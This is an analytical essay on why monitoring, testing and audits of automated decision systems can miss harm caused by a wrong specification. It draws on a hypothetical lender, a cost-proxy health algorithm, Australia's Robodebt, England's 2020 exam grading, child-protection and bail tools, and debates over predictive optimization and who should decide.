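The barriers shared across the categories include a lack of trusted methods, limited access to information about models and incidents, the speed of change, weak incentives and a shortage of skilled staff. Developers and their customers often don't share what they know. A lender that rents a language model, for instance, may never learn that another customer has already found the fault it is looking for. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident tracking.

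The workshops are good evidence of what experts find difficult, but they can't show how often monitoring fails. The report also concentrates on generative AI, so the barriers it describes may matter less to a lender whose model has four inputs.

Another review suggests that the link between alarms and responsibility is weak in research as well as in companies. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) examines 44 studies of monitoring, audit records and similar mechanisms. Many of the studies propose a design or a prototype, but few test it in realistic use. They rarely connect a monitor's signals to a named person who must respond and a record of what that person did. The reviewers' agreement on which full papers to include scored only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so another team might have chosen somewhat different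 studies.

### Whether repairs make people better off

An organisation has to measure what happens to people to learn whether monitoring helps them. Teams in four of the seven focus groups tracked outcomes such as sales, customer satisfaction or prevented losses. Even these teams struggled to tell whether a model had caused any improvement, because the effects were small and the product and the market kept changing. In three sessions, practitioners also described systems whose actions hid the outcomes they needed to measure, as the lender's refusals do.

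A more accurate model doesn't necessarily produce better results either. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez found that across model replacements at the travel site Booking.com, gains in measured accuracy had almost no correlation with gains in business results (−0.1, with a margin of error that included zero). One reason they give is that a model can become better at predicting something that matters little to customers. Accuracy may matter more in lending, where each wrong prediction can mean a bad loan or a lost customer. But a lender that restores its model's AUC from 0.63 to 0.66 should still check whether it refuses fewer good applicants.

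The Cleveland sepsis trial is stronger evidence because it measured patients' health and randomly assigned which patients' doctors got alerts. But it tested only whether using a model helped, not whether monitoring and repairing one did.

The same design would work for monitoring. A company with 400 models could send drift alerts to the owners of a randomly chosen 200 and record the alerts for the other 200 without sending them. After a year, it would compare how many faults the owners in each group repaired, how long the repairs took, and how many customers received a wrong decision in the meantime. The company would still need its ordinary safeguards for both groups, and it should leave out any model whose undetected failure could injure someone.

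## Why can a system that passes every check still harm people?

Even if testing, monitoring, guardrails and audits all worked perfectly, they would leave a gap. They compare a system with its specification, and the specification itself can be wrong. The argument has five steps:

1. Each control compares a system's behaviour with a standard.
2. The organisation takes that standard from the specification.
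3. Whether the system harms people depends on how its behaviour compares with what they need and have a right to.
4. Where the specification departs from those needs and rights, the system can meet every standard and still do harm.
5. Measuring the behaviour more precisely doesn't help, because the fault is in the standard.

Suppose the lender counts anyone who pays more than 30 days late as having defaulted. Seasonal workers often fall behind in winter and catch up in spring. About 12% of them pay late at least once a year, but 99% repay in full. The model predicts a 12% risk for each of them, so the lender refuses them all.

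The controls would find nothing wrong. The predictions are well calibrated, because 12% of past seasonal workers did pay late. The drift monitor would not raise an alert, because the same thing happens every winter. An auditor would confirm that each refusal followed the 10% rule. Testing the model on a million loans instead of 8,500 would give the lender a more precise late-payment rate but no information about who repays.

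The argument's weakest point is its assumption that every standard comes from the specification. An auditor applying a law can find a fault that the organisation wrote into its own rules, and a validator reviewing conceptual soundness may question the definition of default. The argument therefore applies most strongly to routine monitoring and testing, where staff take the target and the limits as given.

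### Boehm, Leveson and the bank supervisors

The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction in 1984 as two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" In the example of the seasonal workers, the lender could answer yes to the first question but not to the second.

Boehm used "verification" for work on the building question and "validation" for work on the product question, so he meant something different by "validation" than bank supervisors do. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give his formal definitions, which are narrower than his questions. Verification compares the result of each stage of development with the requirements from the stage before, and validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. If those requirements are wrong, software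 can pass both checks and still be the wrong product.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, makes a similar argument about safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxins into the surrounding area.

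One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software's designers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

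In her column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that testing can show only whether software is consistent with its requirements, and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. She reports that none of the hundreds of such accidents she has seen in 40 years resulted from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements.

That evidence is striking, but it may understate the value of testing. Aerospace companies test their software heavily, which presumably removes many implementation errors before they can cause an accident. Leveson's claim is also hard to disprove. The server that a technician missed at Knight Capital looks like an implementation error, but Leveson could reply that Knight should have required a second check. If every mistake counts as a missing requirement, the claim is true almost by definition.

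The Federal Reserve and OCC warn against misusing a sound model, which is a narrower version of Leveson's argument. Leveson's column also gives an example of such misuse. Software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Leveson's broader concern is that people can be harmed even when everyone uses a model for its intended purpose.

### A wrong target: predicting cost instead of need

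Many American health systems offer patients with complex health needs extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The care is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial model. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

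The model predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the following year. Cost is a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for how much care the patient needs, which is what the health system wants to know. The choice has some justification, since sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already record costs, and the programme exists partly to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each score with the patient's health and later costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

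The model predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The model predicted lower costs for these patients, and the hospital treated their lower scores as lower need.

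Black patients made up 17.7% of those the model automatically selected for the programme. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, Black patients' share rose to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest:

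| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted illness found the most illness and nearly twice as many Black patients as the model that predicted cost. But it would have done worse in a test of how accurately the models predicted cost, so a validator who followed the specification would have rejected it. The industry usually judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated the ten most widely used ones.

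A model that predicts the proxy better can do more harm. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and so costs $8,000 a year instead of $10,000. A model without data on where they live might give them the same score. If engineers add distance as an input, the model predicts cost more accurately but starts ranking the distant patient lower. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs can have this effect, using the same health programme as one of its cases.

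None of the usual checks would have detected the problem. A drift monitor would have registered no change, because the gap in spending was already in the training data. The model would have passed an accuracy test for both races. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation. A conformity audit, which checks whether a system follows its written rules, could have confirmed that race was not an input and that the hospital applied its thresholds correctly.

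An audit of selection rates, like those New York City requires for hiring software, would have misleadingly pointed to possible discrimination against White patients, because it would not have taken into account how ill anyone was. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the model selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. The impact ratio for White patients is 2.8/4.5, or about 0.63, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

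Review by doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, close enough that the difference could be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Changing the target reduced the disparity far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost as the target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, with no change to the patients, inputs or fitting method.

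Nothing in this case had malfunctioned. If the model's documented purpose was to predict cost, the model was sound and the hospital misused it, but if the purpose was to find patients who needed care, the model was designed with the wrong target. The new target is also imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

### No lawful basis: Australia's Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave only annual income. From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt used this data to look for overpayments. It divided a person's annual income by 26, treated the result as their income in every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported.

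Suppose a student has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 in each. She then leaves the benefit for a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She has earned A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$100. The scheme would therefore calculate that she was overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and owed A$5,200, although she actually owes nothing.

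The tax data and the arithmetic are correct in this example. The error is the assumption that people earn the same amount all year, which was a poor one for this population. The economist Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption.

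What the controls would have reported depends on the standard:

| Check | Compared with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm | Last year's tax data | Pass, unless annual incomes changed sharply |
| Accuracy test | The averaging formula | Pass |
| Accuracy test | Recipients' payslips | Fail |
| Conformity audit | The scheme's own rules | Pass |
| Conformity audit | The Social Security Act | Fail |

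Robodebt is only a partial example of a system that passes every check, because a test on a few hundred people's payslips would have revealed its inaccuracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Act.

A much more accurate formula would not have fixed the legal fault. If a new method had been correct for 95% of the debts, the scheme at its actual scale would still have produced about 40,000 false ones, and officials would still have relied on an estimate where the Act called for actual fortnightly income. Carney also faults the government for making recipients disprove their debts and for not applying the correct standard of proof. Neither fault was in the formula, so measuring its accuracy could not have revealed them.

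Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how the government claimed that Deanna Amato owed A$2,754, sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and seized her tax refund. Using her old address was an ordinary malfunction, and it made the harm worse because the robodebt scheme treated a failure to reply as a reason to proceed. In November 2019 the Federal Court found no evidence that she had earned her income evenly across the year. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the court as calling the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

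Carney reports that the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

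Warnings came from outside the technical controls. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases, but the government kept using the method for three more years. The Royal Commission later recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law.

Model risk management might not have covered the scheme. SR 26-2 applies only to American banks, and its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic such as dividing by 26. A bank that billed its customers using the same method could reasonably omit it from its model inventory, and so might never validate it.

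### Contested values: England's 2020 exam grades

Most people would agree on what went wrong in the health programme and in Robodebt once they knew the facts. England's 2020 exam grades are harder to judge because people disagreed about what a fair grade was.

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades broadly in line with previous years. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, Advanced Extension Awards and Extended Project Qualifications in Summer 2020*, the model did not use the teachers' estimated grades for larger A-level classes. It predicted how many students at each school should get each grade, then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

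In simplified form, the predicted share of a school's students with a given grade was:

P = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The model adjusted this share for how strong this year's students were. In the adjustment, q is the share expected to get the grade based on their earlier exam results, p is the same figure for the school's previous students, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available.

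Suppose a school where nobody has recently earned an A*, the top grade, has a class of 25. Its students are slightly stronger than before, so q is 7% and p is 6%, and r is 0.9. The predicted share of A* grades is 0 + 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%, or about a fifth of one student. The best student in the class would therefore miss an A*, however good her work was.

Students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers gave them, because their school's past results gave too little information. That was statistically sensible, but teachers tended to grade generously, and private schools have more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

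When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, after protests, the government abandoned the model and gave each student the higher of the two grades. About 38% of the final grades were A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019.

A drift alarm that compared the model's grades with those of 2019 would have detected little change, because Ofqual had designed the model to keep the grades similar. The alarm would have gone off after the reversal, when students got the grades that the public preferred.

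Ofqual tested the accuracy of several candidate models by using them to predict the 2019 grades. Even the model it chose gave many students a different grade from the one they had earned. The test was also easier than the real task, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by their actual exam marks. Some of the harm in 2020 was therefore ordinary prediction error, but nobody can measure how much because the 2020 students never sat the exams.

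A conformity audit would probably have shown that Ofqual followed the government's direction. Ofqual's own analysis showed no evidence that the process had introduced bias between groups of students. But even when large groups have similar average results, a student can still lose a university place because of her school's past results.

The case for the model was stronger than the protests suggested. Some teachers graded more generously than others, so using their grades unchanged would penalise students with strict teachers. Higher grades for everyone in 2020 would also disadvantage students from other years who competed for the same jobs and university places. Critics replied that a grade should reflect a student's own work. The Royal Statistical Society also objected to the secrecy around the method. It had offered two experts to advise Ofqual, but they would not accept a confidentiality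 agreement that could have stopped them commenting for years.

Both sides could appeal to Ofqual's legal objectives. Qualifications are supposed to reliably indicate what a student knows and to show a consistent standard over time. Exams normally serve both aims reasonably well. Without exams, Ofqual had to prioritize one. A more accurate model could have reduced the conflict, but Ofqual would still have had to decide which aim should come first.

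That September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the fundamental mistake was believing the public would accept the approach. Ofqual had consulted on its principles in April and received more than 12,000 responses, but nobody knew then whose grades the model would lower.

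## Can the controls be widened to test the design itself?

Good model risk management already examines a model's design, which is the best reply to the claim that controls show only that a system behaves as designed. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC has banks state a model's purpose, question its assumptions, compare its outputs with real outcomes and treat misuse as a model risk.

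This would probably have helped the seasonal workers whom the lender refuses because some pay late, even though 99% repay in full. A validator who asked why the model predicts late payment when the lender wants to avoid losses would find the mistake. In the American health programme, a validator could have compared predicted cost with illness if the documented purpose was to find patients who needed care.

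The reply works when a statement of purpose can expose a badly chosen target. It also helped the seasonal workers that the lender was losing money by refusing them.

### Whose losses count?

The 2026 definition of model risk doesn't specify whose finances it concerns, but the examples the Federal Reserve and OCC give, such as errors in financial statements, all concern the bank's finances. The agencies also describe outcomes analysis as assessing a model "relative to model objectives and business use".

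Suppose the lender introduces late fees, and borrowers who struggle but eventually repay become its most profitable customers. A model that selected these borrowers would meet its objective, and outcomes analysis would show that it was performing well, regardless of how much the fees cost them.

Bank supervisors could reply that model risk guidance exists to keep banks sound and that other laws protect customers. That division is reasonable, but it makes a clean validation file weak evidence of how customers fare.

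Even the lender's 10% threshold depends on whose losses count. A default costs the lender $6,000 and a good loan earns it about $667. The break-even probability of default is:

threshold = gain from a good loan / (gain from a good loan + loss from a default)

Now suppose that a good loan is also worth $1,000 to the borrower, and that a default costs the borrower either $3,000 or $15,000:

| Gains and losses counted | Gain from a good loan | Loss from a default | Threshold |
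|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's only | $667 | $6,000 | 10.0% |
| Both, if a default costs the borrower $3,000 | $1,667 | $9,000 | 15.6% |
| Both, if a default costs the borrower $15,000 | $1,667 | $21,000 | 7.4% |

Counting borrowers' interests could therefore lead the lender to approve more people or fewer. Research could improve the estimates, but someone still has to decide whether a dollar lost by a borrower should count as much as a dollar lost by the lender.

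### Testing whether a proxy measures the right thing

In the social sciences, a measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns this idea into questions an organisation can ask before it builds a predictive tool. An organisation can test a proxy target by comparing the model's scores with a different measure of the same thing, preferably one that the organisation's decisions don't affect.

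Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The model predicts whether a child will enter foster care. Because child-protection staff influence who enters foster care, the model might have learned to predict their decisions rather than the danger to children. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores of 47,305 children with hospital records. Among the 5% with the highest scores, the rate of hospital encounters for injury was 14.5 per 100 children, compared with 4.9 in the lower-scoring half. For injuries linked to abuse, the rates were 2.0 and 0.2.

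These results are good evidence that the score reflects danger as well as staff habits. Scores were not associated with cancer, which suggests that high-scoring children weren't simply in worse health. But cancer usually brings a child to hospital whatever the family's circumstances, so this check can't rule out that some families seek care more readily for minor injuries. These results also don't show whether an investigation makes a child safer.

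### Comparing decisions with and without the system

To find out whether a system helps people, an organisation has to compare what happens with it and without it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model amounts to a change of policy and needs to be evaluated as one. An organisation can randomise which cases get the system. If it plans to introduce the system everywhere, it can start its branches in random order and compare those that have the system with those still waiting.

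The trial in *Better Together?* took place in a Colorado county, where teams of child-protection workers decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups. A combined index of harm was also slightly lower for these children, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

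The model predicted foster care, but the researchers measured hospital visits. Their trial therefore tested the whole design, including the choice of target, which an accuracy test does not check. Workers investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk and fewer of the others. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances, and the benefit did not come from following it mechanically.

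A trial of a bail tool was less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from about 1,900 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of these hearings, the judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75% of those cases, against 70% when the judge had not seen it. But seeing it did not make the judge better at distinguishing people who would miss court or commit a new crime from those who would not. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse, largely because it would have meant requiring cash bail from too many people who would have done neither.

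Better decisions by staff may not lead to better results either. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial, reported by the medical information service epocrates, followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have it.

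That difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error was at least 0.6 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or harm. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, which made any benefit hard to detect.

The lender could run a similar trial of its default model, but its records would cover only the people it approved. It would have to follow up with refused applicants to learn how the refusal affected them, for example by asking whether they borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

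### Looking for harm before release

A trial can only begin once there is a system to try. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, can start while the design is still on paper. The analysts first list the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each action, they ask whether harm could follow if it:

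- does not happen;
- happens when it should not;
- happens too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case. At the lender, one unsafe action is refusing someone who would repay. One possible cause is an incorrect income figure. Another is a definition of default that counts late payment as non-payment, which can lead to the refusal even when every part of the software works correctly.

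Leveson reports that analysts applied STPA to the US ballistic missile defence system shortly before its deployment. They found so many ways it could launch a missile by mistake that dealing with them delayed deployment and testing by six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. STPA is therefore well suited to finding faults in a specification, but it looks only for causes of the losses that analysts list. If the lender's analysts list only unpaid loans, they will miss harm to applicants who are refused.

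An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The lender might claim that its model treats seasonal workers reasonably, and a reader could ask why the evidence concerns late payments and not repayment. This structure makes gaps in the reasoning easier to see for anyone who looks for them.

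In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, so they produced documents to support that assumption.

### Impact assessments

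Impact assessments require an organisation to consider the people a system will affect before using it. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments complete a questionnaire about a planned system and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more outside review and having a human make the final decision.

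Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a model that sorts visitor visa applications. The model can find that a straightforward applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse someone. This is sensible because wrongly refusing someone and wrongly finding them eligible are not equally harmful. The assessment may not have led to this design, though, because the department began trying out the approach in 2018, before the directive took effect.

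Article 27 of the EU AI Act would apply to a lender in Europe that uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness. Before first using the system, the lender would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It would then have to notify the authorities of the results. There are no results to judge yet, because Article 27 is among the high-risk duties that the EU provisionally agreed to postpone.

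Unlike SR 26-2, both schemes require an organisation to record effects on outsiders. But the organisation assesses itself, and accurately describing a harm doesn't always oblige it to abandon the system.

### Using appeals as monitoring data

People who appeal a decision often know something that is missing from the data. A seasonal worker can explain to a lender that she pays late every February and catches up in April. If the lender records the reason for each appeal and its result, a cluster of similar cases can reveal a fault in the design.

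In 2018, the inspector general of the US health department examined denials by Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. From 2014 to 2016, patients and providers appealed only 1% of denials, but the plans overturned 75% of the appealed denials. The high reversal rate was a clear reason to investigate, and the inspector general urged closer oversight of the plans.

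The reversal rate among appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate among all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If 15 of the lender's 1,500 refused applicants appeal in a month and 11 succeed, the lender knows of 11 mistakes. To estimate how many of the other 1,485 refusals were wrong, staff would need to review a random sample of them.

Appeals staff can also repeat a fault in the design. If they only check that the worker's predicted risk is 12% and the threshold is 10%, they will reject her appeal. The lender should therefore study the arguments in unsuccessful appeals too.

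### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Some critics doubt that better testing can fix the practice of making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this practice "predictive optimization" in *Against Predictive Optimization*, and the lender's default model is an example. They argue that such systems should count as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, because the systems generally fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that justify their use.

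They reviewed 387 articles, reports and other sources, found 47 possible examples and studied eight, including tools for bail, hiring, child protection and lending. They raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example at the lender | How far a technical fix could go |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A longer repayment period might prevent the default | A trial can compare the options |
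| The target differs from what people care about | Late payment is not the same as failing to repay | A better target helps, but some mismatch usually remains |
| Training data differ from real use | The model learns only from approved applicants | Random approvals and local tests help |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | A borrower loses her job next year | Better data may help a little |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Good borrowers in one group face more refusals | More data can fix some gaps, but not conflicts between definitions of fairness |
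| People can't effectively contest decisions | An applicant can't tell what to dispute | A simpler model helps, but hearing appeals takes staff |
| People adapt to the measure | Applicants open credit cards to raise their scores | Inputs that are harder to manipulate help |

The conflict between definitions of fairness is mathematical. Suppose every prediction is perfectly calibrated and the lender refuses anyone at 10% or above:

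| | Predicted 5% | Predicted 20% | Would repay | Would repay but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 920 | 160 (17%) |
| Group B | 500 | 500 | 875 | 400 (46%) |

A good borrower in group B is nearly three times as likely to be refused, even though a score of 20% means the same in both groups. The lender could equalise these refusal rates by using different thresholds, but it would be treating people with the same risk differently. Engineers can calculate the results of each choice but can't remove the conflict.

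Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They count studies of similar systems and their own analysis as partial evidence, so the finding is less decisive than it sounds. They also acknowledge that developers could use causal methods to evaluate decisions, or replace complex models with simple ones, but they add that each such change moves a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimization. If a repaired system no longer counts as predictive optimization, the claim that predictive optimization can't be repaired is partly true by definition.

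#### What defenders reply

Defenders of these systems compare them with the human decisions they would replace. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the benefits and costs of algorithms in criminal justice, medicine, education and workplace inspection. In every case, the government would save more than it spent and the public would also benefit.

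Their main example is bail in New York City. An earlier simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce detentions by up to 40% with no more crime or missed court dates. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges using it would achieve a quarter of that, or 1,000 fewer detentions a year. The average stay in jail is 115 days at $1,500 a day, and they assume that one fewer prisoner saves a fifth of this cost:

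115 × $1,500 × 0.2 = $34,500 per detention, or $34.5 million a year

The potential gain is large enough to justify the serious research they recommend, but it does not show that the tool works in court. They had no completed evaluation of how judges used it, and Ludwig runs the research centre that helped the city build it. *Man and machine* concludes from the available studies that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

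The Colorado trial is a better reply because it measured harm to children and found less of it. But workers could ignore the score, and the researchers estimate that following the score alone would have worked less well. The trial therefore supports using predictions to aid judgement, but offers little support for using them to replace it.

The critics' demand that developers justify their systems is still reasonable despite these replies. Results vary too much from place to place for a lender or a court to assume that its own tool helps. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, cite a university advising programme that used student data and raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a trial, and a dropout warning system in Wisconsin that seemed to have little or no effect. Requiring evidence also seems more urgent where people can't go elsewhere, as in bail decisions, than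 where a company is choosing who gets a travel advertisement.

#### Alternatives to better prediction

Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives including simple categories that the public can debate, lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and making the resource less scarce. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) examines when expanding access does more good than improving predictions. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and 60 go to pupils who need them. A better model might raise that number to 70, while adding 20 places with the old model would raise it to 72. The school could compare the cost of each option.

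Choosing whole groups may also work better than choosing individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a model of aid allocation in which choosing individuals works better only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. If need is concentrated in a few schools, for example, a government with little money might do better to help everyone in those schools.

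### Questions that measurement can't settle

Even a successful trial does not establish who had the right to adopt the system. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that this question of legitimacy, whether someone should have power at all, comes before the fairness of how they use it. A more accurate Robodebt would still have lacked a lawful basis. A private lender has more freedom than a government to adopt a system, but that freedom is reduced if borrowers have no other lender.

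Measuring a model's errors also can't determine which ones are worse. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal to use predicted mortality to decide who gets a hip or knee replacement. Withholding surgery from the riskiest tenth of patients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, nearly four for each operation avoided. A more accurate model would improve that ratio, but nobody can calculate from the data how many people should wait in pain to prevent one futile operation.

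Similarly, New York could use a better bail algorithm to detain fewer people, reduce crime, or do some of each. Ludwig and colleagues accept that policymakers still have to choose.

The remaining question is whether a person is owed reasons, or a decision by a human. On one view, reasons and human decisions are only ways to reduce errors, so an accurate system could do without them. On another, someone who faces jail is entitled to an explanation and a hearing even if neither would change the result. Surveys could measure how many people hold each view, but a majority's preference would not establish what an individual is owed.

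### Should assurance staff rule on these questions?

Validators and auditors have good reasons to question the target and the threshold. They can see the data, they understand the design, and they may be the only people with the standing to delay a launch. If they don't question these choices, whatever the developers or sales team chose will probably go unchallenged. A validator who notices that the lender profits from struggling borrowers should be able to say so, even if the model met its objective.

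The argument against giving validators the final decision is that statistical expertise gives them no special authority over other people's interests. The lender pays them, and the applicants it refuses had no say in choosing them. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive systems already shift authority from public representatives to technocrats, and that agencies often delegate policy to software companies without realising it. Moving those decisions to an assurance team would still leave them with technical staff.

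A better arrangement would let assurance staff raise a question and delay a release until someone with proper authority answers it. That may be a minister or a legislature for a public agency, while for the lender it is senior managers acting within laws that protect borrowers. The staff would record who made the decision, with what evidence and over which objections.

They should also look for objections outside the organisation. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that a justification should convince the people the adviser is dealing with, come from actively seeking as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, and remain provisional. At the lender, that would mean asking seasonal workers and refused applicants about the definition of default before the model goes live, and reopening the question when their appeals raise something new.
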